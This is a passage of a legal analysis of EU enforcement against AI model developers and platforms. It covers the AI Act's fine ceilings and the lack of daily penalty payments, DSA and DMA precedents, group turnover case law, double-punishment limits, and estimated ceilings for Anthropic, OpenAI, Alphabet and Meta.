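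A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €10 billion sells a chatbot built on its own model. The AI Office adopts a decision demanding information about the chatbot's safeguards and sends a separate request under Article 91 for documents about how the developer tested the model. The developer ignores both for 60 days after the deadlines.

For the chatbot, the AI Office could impose daily payments of up to about €1.4 million, or €82 million over 60 days if they ran from the deadline, and could also fine the developer up to €300 million for disobeying the decision. For the model, it could impose a fine of up to €300 million but no daily payments. The developer would therefore have a financial reason to answer the questions about the chatbot first, even if the model posed the greater danger.

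The AI Office may be able to narrow this gap by requesting information about the model when it investigates the chatbot. A chatbot's safeguards depend largely on the model inside it, so some of the same test results could be relevant to both. Article 75a restricts the use of such information to "the purpose of this Regulation", meaning the AI Act as a whole, so it does not seem to stop the AI Office from using the information in a case about the model.

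The method has limits. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and a developer could challenge a demand that had little to do with the product. Recital 33 of the amending regulation also bars the AI Office from using a more general power to avoid the conditions on its specific ones. The method does not work when the model is not yet part of any product the AI Office supervises, which could matter in the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic if the models involved were still unreleased.

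### Whether fines could replace daily payments

The obvious substitute for daily payments is the fine of up to 3 percent for ignoring an information request or failing to carry out a measure under Article 93. The maximum fine is the larger sum for about the first seven months, because daily payments at the maximum rate would take 219 days to reach it.

A single fine still puts less pressure than a daily payment on a company that has already decided not to comply. A daily payment adds a known amount for each day until the company complies. Delay may also increase a single fine, because the Commission must consider how long the infringement lasted, but the company cannot know by how much, and the fine can never exceed the ceiling. Once the fine is imposed, further delay adds nothing to what the company owes unless the Commission starts new proceedings.

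The Commission could try to fine the provider repeatedly, since Article 101 does not limit it to one fine per company. To match the maximum daily payments, it would have to impose a fine of 1.25 percent of annual turnover every three months, or €125 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. The 3 percent ceiling would not prevent this, because each fine would be well below it.

Fining a provider again for the same refusal may conflict with the rule against punishing anyone twice for the same offence, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees. A provider would argue that its continuing refusal is a single infringement for which it has already been fined. The Commission would answer that the refusal after the first fine is new conduct. Its argument would be stronger if it sent a new request with a new deadline and fined the provider for ignoring that one. The implementing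 regulation mentions "continuing or repeated conduct" when it sets the limitation period, but it does not settle whether each repetition has its own ceiling.

Repeated fines are also difficult because the Commission has to establish fault and repeat the whole hearing procedure for each one. Showing intention should be easy the second time, but the rest would still take months if the provider used its rights fully, so a new fine every quarter seems unrealistic.

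The Commission could also threaten to take the model off the EU market. If the EU accounts for more than 5 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover, losing those sales would reduce its daily revenue by more than the maximum daily payment. But such an order would cut off every customer that relies on the model, and the Commission would struggle to justify that over a missing document. The order would also have no effect on a model the developer had never released.

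Repeated fines are a slow and legally uncertain substitute for daily penalty payments, and withdrawing a model from the market is too drastic for most disputes. The gap matters most in long disputes over information or a modest corrective measure.

### Threats under the DSA and the DMA

How much this missing power matters also depends on whether the Commission uses it under other laws. The Commission has threatened daily payments in every DSA fining decision so far, but it does not appear to have imposed any under that law.

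The first such warning went to the social network X in December 2025. SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that X had 60 working days to explain how it would end the deceptive use of its blue ticks, and 90 working days to submit an action plan on its advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

The Commission accepted that plan on 16 July 2026 (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures, and the Commission responded by clarifying several points. X has six months to carry out the plan, so the Commission will probably not have grounds for daily payments over these two breaches before mid-January 2027, more than a year after the fine.

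The Commission gave the marketplaces Temu and AliExpress the same warning when it fined them in 2026. Temu had until 28 August to submit an action plan (European Commission, 2026). The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) includes the warning of daily payments, and the Dutch regulator ACM gives AliExpress's deadline for a plan as 20 October. The two-month review could then run until about 20 December. The DSA's daily payments are therefore slow to start unless a platform submits no plan at all.

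Deadlines under the DMA are shorter, but the Commission has been no quicker to act on them. When it fined Apple and Meta in April 2025, it gave them 60 days to comply or risk periodic penalty payments, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Daily News*. The period ended on 26 June. A Commission spokesperson said beforehand that nothing would happen automatically on that date, 9to5Mac reported. The Commission would first analyse what each company was doing and then let it respond.

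Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability*, a critical blog post on the later settlements, argues that Apple remained in breach after the April 2025 decision and that the Commission never imposed daily payments for the continued breach. Apple's new terms for app developers took effect on 18 August 2026, 418 days after the deadline. Apple's turnover in the financial year to September 2024 was about $391 billion, so the maximum daily payment was about $54 million, or some $22 billion for the whole period. The Commission was very unlikely to impose close to that total, but even a tenth of it would have been several times Apple's original fine of €500 million.

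It is hard to tell how much the threat achieved. Meta did agree to offer users a version of Facebook and Instagram with less personalised advertising, and Apple dropped two of the fees it charged when developers sent customers to outside websites. Wolters Kluwer's post argues that Apple's new commissions still break the law, and that rivals cannot challenge a settlement reached in private without a formal decision. The threat may have helped the Commission in these negotiations, but the companies may also have delayed because they correctly guessed that the Commission would not carry it out.

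Google received a similar 60-day deadline in July 2026, which expired on 21 September, according to PPC Land (2026). Google rejected the finding about its search results within hours and said it was considering an appeal. But on the same day, The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026) reported that the company would probably avoid further fines because regulators were pleased with its progress. The Commission seems to prefer progress towards compliance to daily penalty payments, which is consistent with its stated preference for dialogue with AI developers.

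### What the payments achieved against Microsoft

The Commission has used daily payments in competition law, where it has long had the same 5 percent maximum. In March 2004 it fined Microsoft €497 million for abusing its dominant position and ordered the company to give makers of rival server software the technical information their products needed to work with Windows. Microsoft did not supply adequate documentation, and in November 2005 the Commission threatened it with up to €2 million a day from 15 December.

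In July 2006 the Commission fixed Microsoft's penalty payment at €1.5 million a day for the 187 days from 16 December 2005 to 20 June 2006, a total of €280.5 million. Microsoft's annual turnover was about $40 billion, so the legal maximum was roughly $5.5 million a day, and the Commission charged about a third of that. It also raised the threatened rate to €3 million a day for continued non-compliance.

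Microsoft delivered revised documentation later in 2006, but the dispute continued over the price it charged for the information. In October 2007 it cut the price to a level the Commission accepted. In February 2008 the Commission imposed a further €899 million for the unreasonable prices Microsoft had charged before the cut. The General Court reduced this to €860 million in 2012.

Microsoft thus paid about €1.14 billion for disobeying the order, more than twice the original fine. The payments probably helped bring about compliance, since the fine alone had not produced usable documentation and Microsoft improved it after the July 2006 decision. But the company took 22 months to comply after the payments began. It did not concede on price until five weeks after the General Court upheld the 2004 decision, so the loss in court may have mattered as much as the money.

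The case also suggests that the gap in Article 101 is smaller in practice than it looks in the text. To collect the money from Microsoft, the Commission had to adopt two further decisions, each after hearing the company and each open to appeal. Fining an AI developer repeatedly would take similar work. The main advantage of daily payments was that the Commission could charge Microsoft for every day of delay without treating each new period as a separate infringement.

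## Whose turnover counts, and what happens when both laws apply

A percentage ceiling depends on whose turnover the Commission uses. Suppose a group with a worldwide turnover of €100 billion keeps its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with a turnover of €500 million. Three percent of the group's turnover is €3 billion, while 3 percent of the subsidiary's is €15 million. Using the group's turnover instead of the subsidiary's raises the ceiling by a factor of 200, whereas the DSA's higher percentage only doubles it.

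Neither law explicitly specifies whether a fine ceiling is based on the turnover of the provider alone or of its whole group. Rulings on other EU laws suggest that the whole group's turnover counts, though the argument is stronger for some companies than for others. A company that runs both an AI model and a large platform can face several ceilings at once. OpenAI has been such a company since August 2026.

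### The wording of the two laws

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines on model providers at 3 percent of "their annual total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year". Article 74 of the DSA likewise refers to the provider's turnover. Read literally, both articles count only the sales in the accounts of the company that provides the model or runs the platform.

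Other EU provisions refer to the "undertaking", a competition law term for a whole economic unit, even one made up of several companies. Article 99 of the AI Act, which covers finished AI systems, uses the term when it sets its percentages. The DMA, which lawmakers negotiated alongside the DSA, defines an undertaking to include all companies under common control. Lawmakers evidently knew how to refer to a group, so a company could argue that they chose not to in Article 101 of the AI Act and Article 74 of the DSA.

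Companies can draw another argument from the 2026 amendment. The amended Article 75(1), which sets out which AI systems the AI Office supervises, distinguishes between "the same provider" and "providers forming part of the same undertaking". One undertaking can therefore contain several providers, so "provider" in the AI Act does not simply mean a group.

### What the Court of Justice has decided about groups

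The leading rulings concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) dealt with a German property company whose subsidiaries owned about 163,000 homes. Berlin's data protection authority had fined the parent company €14.4 million for failing to ensure that tenants' data could be erased when no longer needed.

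The Court held that a company is liable under the GDPR's own test if it determines why and how personal data is processed. The concept of an undertaking matters only for the amount of the fine. If the company belongs to an undertaking, the ceiling is a percentage of the undertaking's worldwide turnover.

The Court gave two reasons for this. Under recital 150 of the GDPR, authorities should give "undertaking" the meaning it has in competition law. The Court also held that a fine can be effective, proportionate and dissuasive only if the authority takes account of the real economic capacity of the company that has to pay it.

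The second case, *ILVA*, concerned a Danish furniture chain that had allegedly kept the data of at least 350,000 former customers for too long. ILVA had a turnover of about €241 million, and the group that owned it had about €881 million. The GDPR's ceiling is 4 percent of turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. Using the group's turnover, the ceiling is about €35 million. Using only ILVA's, it would be €20 million, because 4 percent of ILVA's turnover is less than €10 million.

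Danish prosecutors asked for a fine of about €201,000, based partly on the group's turnover. The trial court imposed about €13,400. It reasoned that only ILVA was on trial, and that ILVA ran an independent retail business.

In its *Arrêt de la Cour (cinquième chambre)* (2025), the Court of Justice confirmed that the group's turnover determines the ceiling, but added that calculating the ceiling is separate from setting the fine. To set the fine, the authority must consider the gravity and duration of the breach, the fault involved and other circumstances. Where relevant, it must also consider the company's real economic capacity, including whether the company belongs to a larger group. A subsidiary with a rich parent may therefore pay more, but its fine does not have to rise in proportion to the ceiling.

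### How far these rulings carry over

The Court's first reason does not apply here, because neither the AI Act nor the DSA has a counterpart to recital 150. The second applies well to the AI Act, because Article 101 of that Act also requires fines to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. A ceiling of €15 million for a laboratory inside a group with a turnover of €100 billion would make that hard to achieve.

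*Deutsche Wohnen* also weakens the companies' argument from Article 75(1). Since liability and the ceiling are separate questions, "provider" can mean a single company while the ceiling is still based on its group's turnover.

Article 74 of the DSA does not contain the three-part formula, but it also sets no fixed amount, which helps the Commission argue that the whole group's turnover counts. If only the provider's own turnover counted, a group could run its platform through a subsidiary with almost no revenue and reduce the ceiling to almost nothing. Under the AI Act, doing the same would still leave a ceiling of €15 million. The Court of Justice would probably be reluctant to interpret the DSA in a way that made its fines so easy to avoid.

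Competition law supports the group reading less directly. It caps fines at 10 percent of the undertaking's turnover, but the undertaking is also the entity that breaks the rules, whereas the AI Act and the DSA place the duties on the provider.

The group reading seems more likely to prevail, particularly under the AI Act. The strongest argument against it is that EU law requires a clear basis for penalties, and lawmakers could have removed the doubt with one word. The Commission has never used Article 101, so no court has had a chance to rule on the question.

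In some cases the Commission could avoid the dispute by treating the parent company as the provider. The AI Act's definition of a provider includes a company that has a model developed and places it on the market under its own name. A parent that sells its laboratory's model under its own brand would fit, so its own turnover would count even on a literal reading.

### When companies form one undertaking

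Competition law treats a parent and a subsidiary as one undertaking if the subsidiary essentially follows the parent's instructions instead of deciding independently how to behave on the market. *Judgment of the General Court (Third Chamber)* (2012) applied this test to 1. garantovaná, a Slovak investment company that owned more than 70 percent of a chemicals producer in a cartel.

If the parent owns all of the subsidiary, the Commission may presume that it exercises this decisive influence unless the parent proves otherwise. If it owns less, the Commission needs evidence that the parent actually used its influence. The General Court found it sufficient that 1. garantovaná's own directors held most of the seats on the producer's board for almost the entire period of the cartel, even though the company described itself as a purely financial investor that stayed out of daily management.

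**Stand-alone developers.** Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025. Minority stakes like these do not trigger the presumption. An investor's turnover would count only if the Commission could show that the investor actually directed the developer's conduct.

The literal reading could still lower the ceiling for a stand-alone developer that sells through subsidiaries. For example, OpenAI Ireland Limited issues the DSA transparency reports for ChatGPT. If only that company's turnover counted, the ceiling would depend on how much of OpenAI's sales the group chose to book in Ireland. On the group reading, the ceiling would be based on OpenAI's worldwide sales.

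Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google sells Gemini under its own name, so it is probably the provider. Because Google earns nearly all of Alphabet's revenue, the dispute over "their" turnover would make little difference. At most, it would decide whether Alphabet's smaller businesses, such as the robotaxi company Waymo, are included.

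**X, xAI and SpaceX.** The dispute matters much more for companies associated with Elon Musk. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, bought the social network X in March 2025, and the rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, bringing both into its group. The presumption applies to either company if SpaceX owns all of it, and SpaceX's income from rocket launches and satellite internet could then raise the ceiling for a breach involving a chatbot or a social network.

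Before February 2026, the main link between SpaceX and the other two companies was Musk. When the same people control several companies and hold key management posts in them, the General Court accepts this as evidence of a single undertaking. The Commission would still have had to prove that the companies acted as one in practice, which is hard to show for a rocket manufacturer and a social network.

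SpaceX would have a good argument for excluding its turnover from the fine ceiling for breaches that ended before the acquisition. In *YKK*, a 2014 cartel case, the Court of Justice held that the ceiling for the period before a takeover depends on the acquired company's own turnover if the new parent was not responsible for that period. The same reasoning could apply to X, although the Court has not extended it to the DSA.

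### Which year counts

The "preceding" financial year most naturally means the year before the Commission's decision. The GDPR uses the same phrase, and Data Protection Report's *EDPB publishes guidance on calculating GDPR fines* (2022) explains that data protection authorities count back from the fining decision, not from the infringement or a later court ruling. A long appeal therefore does not change the ceiling.

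The date of the decision can matter a great deal for a fast-growing company. A hypothetical developer breaks the rules in 2026. Its financial year is the calendar year, and its turnover doubles every year.

| Date of the decision | Year that counts | Turnover | 3 percent ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2025 | €10 billion | €300 million |
| January 2027 | 2026 | €20 billion | €600 million |
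| January 2028 | 2027 | €40 billion | €1.2 billion |

A delay of a few weeks over the new year would double the ceiling, though not necessarily the fine. This gives a growing company some reason to settle early and a shrinking one a reason to draw out the case.

Exchange rates also affect the ceiling, since the leading American developers earn and report in dollars. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Advocate General J. Kokott suggests to uphold the Commission’s fines calculation methods* (2016) describes a dispute between the Commission and the British glassmaker Pilkington over which rate to use. The Commission converted Pilkington's turnover at the European Central Bank's average rate for the last full business year before the decision. Pilkington wanted the rate at the time of the decision, which would have lowered its ceiling and saved it almost €40 million. The Advocate General, who advises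 the Court, sided with the Commission, and the Court dismissed Pilkington's appeal later that year.

For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, the 3 percent ceiling is about €273 million at an average rate of $1.10 to the euro and €250 million at $1.20.

### When the preceding year is misleading

The Commission can use turnover from a different year if the preceding one gives a false picture of the company. The main authority is *Britannia Alloys*, a zinc phosphate cartel case. Britannia had sold its business in 1997, so it had no turnover when the Commission fined it in 2001. According to Agence Europe's *Court confirms fine imposed by Commission in 2001*, the company argued that zero turnover accurately reflected its position. The Commission used its 1996 turnover instead, and the EU courts upheld the fine.

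The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in the appeal by 1. garantovaná. The Commission fined that company €19.6 million in July 2009, although 10 percent of its turnover for the preceding year was only €2.1 million. Because the company had sold off assets in 2008 and was considering closing down, the Commission used its turnover for 2007, when it was still operating normally.

1. garantovaná objected that the law specified the preceding year and that the Commission had the figures for it. The Court answered that the Commission was not departing from the rule. It was determining which year was the relevant one, in light of the facts and the need for a fine that deters. The company owed more than nine times what it had believed to be the legal maximum.

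The AI Act's wording is close enough for the Commission to rely on these cases. If a developer moved its models and customers to a new company during an investigation, the Commission could base the ceiling on the last normal year before the transfer.

Fast-growing developers might cite the same cases to argue for a lower ceiling. *Britannia Alloys* calls for a turnover that reflects the company's real situation during the infringement, so a company that had since quadrupled its sales could propose an earlier year. This would probably fail, because the exception applies when the preceding year's turnover gives no useful indication of the company's actual economic situation, and a company that has grown through ordinary sales can afford a larger fine. A company would have a better argument if a single exceptional payment had inflated that year's turnover.

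### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category with the same main duties and fine ceilings as very large online platforms. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reported that this was the first such designation of an AI chatbot. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Commission did not designate Claude that day.

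The designation is based on ChatGPT's ability to search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the number of search users in the EU at 159.1 million, about three and a half times the threshold. They note that many conversations involve no search, which is why the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service".

It is unclear how far the DSA's duties extend beyond ChatGPT's search engine. A recital of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) limits the law to the provider's services that fall within its scope. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network, not its private messaging. But they also argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a "related system" of the search engine, because the DSA requires risk assessments to cover such systems.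 In any case, how the model selects and ranks sources affects search results.

Article 74 bases the ceiling on the provider's total turnover, however narrow the duties are. If OpenAI breached a duty that covers only search, its turnover from subscriptions and sales to software developers would still count. OpenAI has also announced that it will show advertisements in ChatGPT in Europe, and it will have to keep a public archive of them.

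The DMA may become the third law to apply. It does not list generative AI among the services it regulates, but it does list search engines. Vermeulen and Lemoine think it is no longer far-fetched that the Commission will bring ChatGPT under the DMA, provided OpenAI meets its separate thresholds.

### What the AI Office supervises

The AI Office's powers over finished AI systems now overlap with the DSA. Under the amended Article 75(1), the Office is solely responsible for systems built on a developer's own model, whether they come from the developer or from another company in the same undertaking. A group therefore cannot move its chatbot to a national regulator by putting the model and the chatbot in separate subsidiaries. National authorities remain responsible for some sensitive areas, including AI in products such as medical devices, and systems used by the police, border authorities,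 banks or courts.

When a chatbot is part of a very large online platform or search engine, or qualifies as one itself, the AI Office is responsible even if the model comes from another group. If the model does come from another group, the Commission would calculate the platform's fine from one undertaking's turnover and the model developer's fine from that of another, unrelated undertaking.

Recital 32 of the amending regulation makes the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits the "first point of entry" for an AI system inside a platform. The Commission's DSA staff may ask the AI Office for its opinion on them, and the AI Office can still investigate afterwards. A DSA case may therefore often come first.

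### One chatbot inside a platform

A hypothetical group has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion. Its laboratory, a subsidiary with a turnover of €500 million, develops a model with systemic risk and a chatbot based on it. Another subsidiary, with a turnover of €4 billion, runs a very large social network and builds the chatbot into it. Users find that the chatbot will produce realistic sexual images of people they know, and the images spread across the network.

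| Possible breach | Law and percentage | Ceiling on the group's turnover | Ceiling on the subsidiary's own turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory did not properly assess the model's risks, or misled the Commission about them | AI Act, Article 101: 3 percent | €300 million | €15 million |
| It released a chatbot that the AI Act prohibits | AI Act, Article 99: 7 percent | €700 million | €35 million |
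| It did not mark the images as AI-generated | AI Act, Article 99: 3 percent | €300 million | €15 million |
| It misled the AI Office about the chatbot | AI Act, Article 99: 1 percent | €100 million | €7.5 million |
| The network did not assess the risks of adding the chatbot | DSA, Article 74: 6 percent | €600 million | €240 million |
| It misled the Commission about those risks | DSA, Article 74: 1 percent | €100 million | €40 million |
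| Either company misused personal data | GDPR: 4 percent | €400 million | Does not apply after *ILVA* |

The 7 percent ceiling depends on whether the laboratory breached the ban on certain systems that create intimate images without consent. The laboratory broke the ban, even without intending such images, if they were a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the chatbot lacked adequate safeguards. Article 99 refers to undertakings, so the three fines under it are also more likely to be based on the group's turnover.

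The combined ceiling for failing to assess the model's risks, releasing a prohibited chatbot, neglecting the network's risks and misusing personal data would be €2 billion, or 20 percent of the group's turnover. The AI Office and the Commission could add daily penalty payments over the chatbot and the network if the companies disobeyed their decisions. The actual fines are unlikely to come close to €2 billion, partly because EU law restricts how often authorities can punish the same conduct.

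### The rule against double punishment

The Charter's rule against trying or punishing anyone twice (*ne bis in idem*) can apply to administrative fines severe enough to count as criminal in nature. Fines worth several percent of turnover are very probably severe enough.

The rule does not always prevent two fines. The Court of Justice's 2022 judgment in *bpost* concerned a Belgian postal company that had faced a €2.3 million fine from the postal regulator and then a €37.4 million fine from the competition authority over the same system of discounts. The Court held that the rule applies if the person and the facts are the same, even if the two laws describe the offence differently. A second case is still allowed if the two laws pursue different aims, companies can foresee that both may apply, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the combined penalties match the seriousness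 of the conduct.

Recital 32 of the amending regulation closely follows this judgment. Under it, the authorities enforcing the AI Act and the DSA should coordinate, respect *ne bis in idem*, and take account of fines already imposed on the same provider for the same conduct, so that the overall penalty is proportionate. This does not require the second authority to subtract the first fine, and a recital cannot by itself reduce a ceiling.

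The recital also refers only to fines imposed by a "final decision". If that excludes decisions still under appeal, the second authority could be ready to act years before it had a final fine to take into account. The general principle of proportionality would still apply, and a court could reduce the second fine.

The order of the cases affects how well the company is protected. If the DSA fine comes first, the AI Office has to consider it when setting a fine for the chatbot, because Article 99 lists fines by other authorities for the same conduct as a factor. If the AI Office acts first, the company has to rely on the recital and on proportionality, because Article 74 of the DSA has no such factor. Article 101 has none either, so the company is in the same position if a fine for the model comes later.

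In the example, much would depend on whether the breaches consist of the same facts. Testing a model badly during development and neglecting the risks of a social network are different failures, possibly years apart, so separate fines would be relatively easy to defend. They would be harder to defend if both were for releasing the chatbot on the network without safeguards, because the company could reasonably argue that the AI Office and the Commission's DSA staff were punishing the same decision.

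The group's position on turnover could undermine its *ne bis in idem* defence. It would argue for lower ceilings on the ground that the laboratory and the network are separate companies whose turnovers should not be combined, but the defence would require it to show that both fines punish the same person.

Recital 32 also bars authorities from using information obtained under the AI Act to enforce the DSA, or the reverse, unless the undertaking agrees. Although the Commission enforces both laws, its two teams may therefore have to request the same documents separately, and the undertaking risks a separate fine for each misleading answer.

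## What the ceilings amount to for frontier AI developers

If the Commission fined Anthropic under the AI Act before 2027, the ceiling would be about $138 million. OpenAI's would be about $390 million, Meta's about $6 billion and Alphabet's about $12 billion. From January 2027, turnover for 2026 will count instead of turnover for 2025, which will raise Anthropic's ceiling to roughly $1.5 billion and OpenAI's to about $1 billion. Neither company is under formal investigation yet, so any fine on them will almost certainly come in 2027 or later, under the higher ceilings.

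### Audited turnover, reported revenue and run rates

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has published its accounts. It listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and US law required it to include audited annual accounts in its prospectus (Form S-1). According to the research firm Sacra, the prospectus gives Anthropic's 2025 turnover as $4.585 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, gives $4.6 billion from an earlier draft. Sacra also estimates that Anthropic had an annual revenue run rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025. Mistaking that for the year's turnover would nearly double the calculated ceiling.

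Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter, or $33.2 billion over nine months, according to the amended prospectus of 2 November quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). These interim figures are unaudited, but the Commission would use full-year accounts anyway.

OpenAI's revenue figures come from press reports about what it told investors. They put 2025 revenue at about $13.1 billion. For 2026, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a report of about $5.7 billion in the first quarter, and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives $6.7 billion for the second and $10 billion for the third. The total for the three quarters is about $22.4 billion.

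The two companies also count revenue differently. Dina notes that Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 for access to a model and the cloud company keeps $20. The developer's revenue is $100 under Anthropic's method and $80 under OpenAI's, so the sale raises a 3% ceiling by $3 or $2.40. OpenAI's ceiling is therefore somewhat lower than it would be under Anthropic's method.

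Run rates are even less suitable for calculating a ceiling. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI calculates its run rate by adding income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of customer usage. This run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November. Three percent of that is $1.5 billion, nearly four times the ceiling based on OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue.

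### The ceilings in money

The table uses group-wide turnover for Alphabet and Meta. It gives part-year revenue only for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose sales have already far exceeded their 2025 totals.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover in 2025 | $4.6 billion | About $13.1 billion | $402.8 billion | $201.0 billion |
| Basis for the 2025 figure | Audited accounts | Press reports | Audited accounts | Audited accounts |
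| 3 percent of 2025 turnover | $138 million | $393 million | $12.1 billion | $6.0 billion |
| 6 percent of 2025 turnover | $275 million | $786 million | $24.2 billion | $12.1 billion |
| Revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion, unaudited | About $22.4 billion, press reports | | |
| 3 percent of that revenue | $997 million | $672 million | | |
| 6 percent of that revenue | $2.0 billion | $1.3 billion | | |
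| Valuation | $1.75 trillion | $1.25 trillion, a target | Below $5.1 trillion | Below $5.1 trillion |
| 3 percent of 2025 turnover as a share of valuation | 0.008 percent | 0.03 percent | Over 0.24 percent | Over 0.12 percent |

Anthropic's valuation is from the close of its first day of trading, as reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News. Apple was the most valuable listed company at $5.1 trillion, according to the same report. Alphabet and Meta must be worth less, so their ceilings are at least the shares of valuation in the last row.

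The 6 percent ceiling in the table is hypothetical for Anthropic, because the Commission has not designated Claude under the DSA. It applies to Alphabet and Meta, which run several very large online platforms. OpenAI's extra duties under the DSA start in January 2027, and a fine that year could reach about $2 billion.

The figures for two other developers are too rough for the table. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was worth about $1.95 trillion in November, according to ABC News. In June 2025, before SpaceX bought xAI and X, Elon Musk forecast that it would have revenue of about $15.5 billion that year. Three percent of that forecast is $465 million, or 0.02 percent of SpaceX's valuation. Adding the revenue of the companies it bought would raise the ceiling.

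The French developer Mistral raised money in September 2025 at a valuation of €11.7 billion. Its annualized revenue passed $400 million only in early 2026, so its 2025 turnover was almost certainly below €500 million and the fixed €15 million ceiling applies. That ceiling is 0.13 percent of that valuation, about 16 times the share for Anthropic.

### Eleven days of sales

A fine at the AI Act's ceiling of 3 percent of annual turnover equals about 11 days of a company's sales in the preceding year (0.03 × 365), provided its turnover was at least €500 million. Below that, the fixed €15 million ceiling applies and equals more days of sales, about 55 for a developer with a turnover of €100 million. The 6 percent ceiling for very large online platforms equals about 22 days of sales.

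The comparison works well for Alphabet and Meta, whose sales grew by about 15 and 22 percent in 2025. At those rates, eleven days of the previous year's sales equal nine or ten days of current sales.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic sold about $184 million worth of services a day, enough to match its $138 million fine ceiling in 18 hours. OpenAI sold about $109 million worth a day and needed less than four days to match its ceiling of $393 million.

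### What fast growth does to the ceiling

Let T be turnover in the year before the decision, and suppose sales grow g-fold in the year of the decision. The ceiling is 0.03 × T and current sales are g × T. As a share of current sales, the ceiling is therefore:

0.03 × T / (g × T) = 0.03/g, or 3/g percent.

If Anthropic's fourth quarter only matches its third, its turnover for 2026 will be about $50 billion, 11 times the 2025 figure. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annual run rate reached $80 billion by the end of October, and a quarter at that pace would bring the total to about $53 billion. The same two methods put OpenAI's 2026 turnover at $32 billion to $35 billion, about 2.5 times the 2025 figure.

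| Growth in sales during the year of the decision | Ceiling as a share of that year's sales | Days of that year's sales |
|---|---|---|
| Sales halve (g = 0.5) | 6 percent | 22 |
| No growth (g = 1) | 3 percent | 11 |
| OpenAI in 2026 (g of about 2.5) | 1.2 percent | 4 |
| Anthropic in 2026 (g of about 11) | 0.27 percent | 1 |

As a result, Anthropic's ceiling in December 2026 is only about a third of OpenAI's, even though Anthropic outsold OpenAI in both the second and third quarters of that year. In January 2027, Anthropic's ceiling will be about 50 percent higher than OpenAI's, even if neither company changes its safety practices.

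Growth can also raise a ceiling relative to sales at the time of the breach. If the Commission decides n years after the breach and sales grow g-fold every year, the ceiling is 0.03 × gⁿ⁻¹ times turnover in the year of the breach. For example, if Anthropic committed a breach in 2026, its sales doubled in 2027 and the Commission decided in 2028, the ceiling would be 6 percent of its 2026 turnover, or about $3 billion.

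A company that broke the rules while it was small and has since grown could therefore face a ceiling much larger than anything it could have earned from the breach at the time. But it would also have much more money to pay the fine. Its current sales are the better guide to whether it can afford the fine, though its sales at the time of the breach are more relevant to whether the breach was worthwhile.

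When a company grows quickly, a ceiling based on the previous year's turnover is a smaller share of its current sales, but this effect will probably shrink as growth slows. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144 percent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by 47 percent from the second to the third. Landymore reports that OpenAI's run rate was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier. If OpenAI sold $50 billion worth of services in 2027, a ceiling of about $1 billion, based on its 2026 turnover, would be 2 percent of its 2027 sales, not far below the nominal 3 percent.

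### The ceiling as a share of valuation

As a share of a company's valuation, the AI Act's ceiling is 0.03 × T/V, where T is annual turnover and V is the valuation. This share is smallest for companies valued at a high multiple of their turnover, usually because investors expect much higher sales later. Anthropic's first-day valuation was about 380 times its 2025 turnover. OpenAI's target valuation is about 95 times its reported 2025 revenue, and Alphabet's valuation is at most about 13 times its turnover.

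Alphabet would have to be worth more than $150 trillion for its ceiling to be as small relative to its valuation as Anthropic's. The gap will be much smaller in January. With turnover of $50 billion for 2026, Anthropic's ceiling would be 0.09 percent of its first-day valuation, and OpenAI's would be about 0.08 percent of its target valuation. Both are still less than half of Alphabet's minimum of 0.24 percent.

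Published valuations of Anthropic differ a lot, even for the same day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) values the company at about $1.5 trillion, based on the issue price of $83 a share. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, which gives the $1.75 trillion in the table. A Chinese report, 财联社's *Anthropic首日大涨17%，市值1.27万亿美元* (2026), gives $1.27 trillion at the same closing price.

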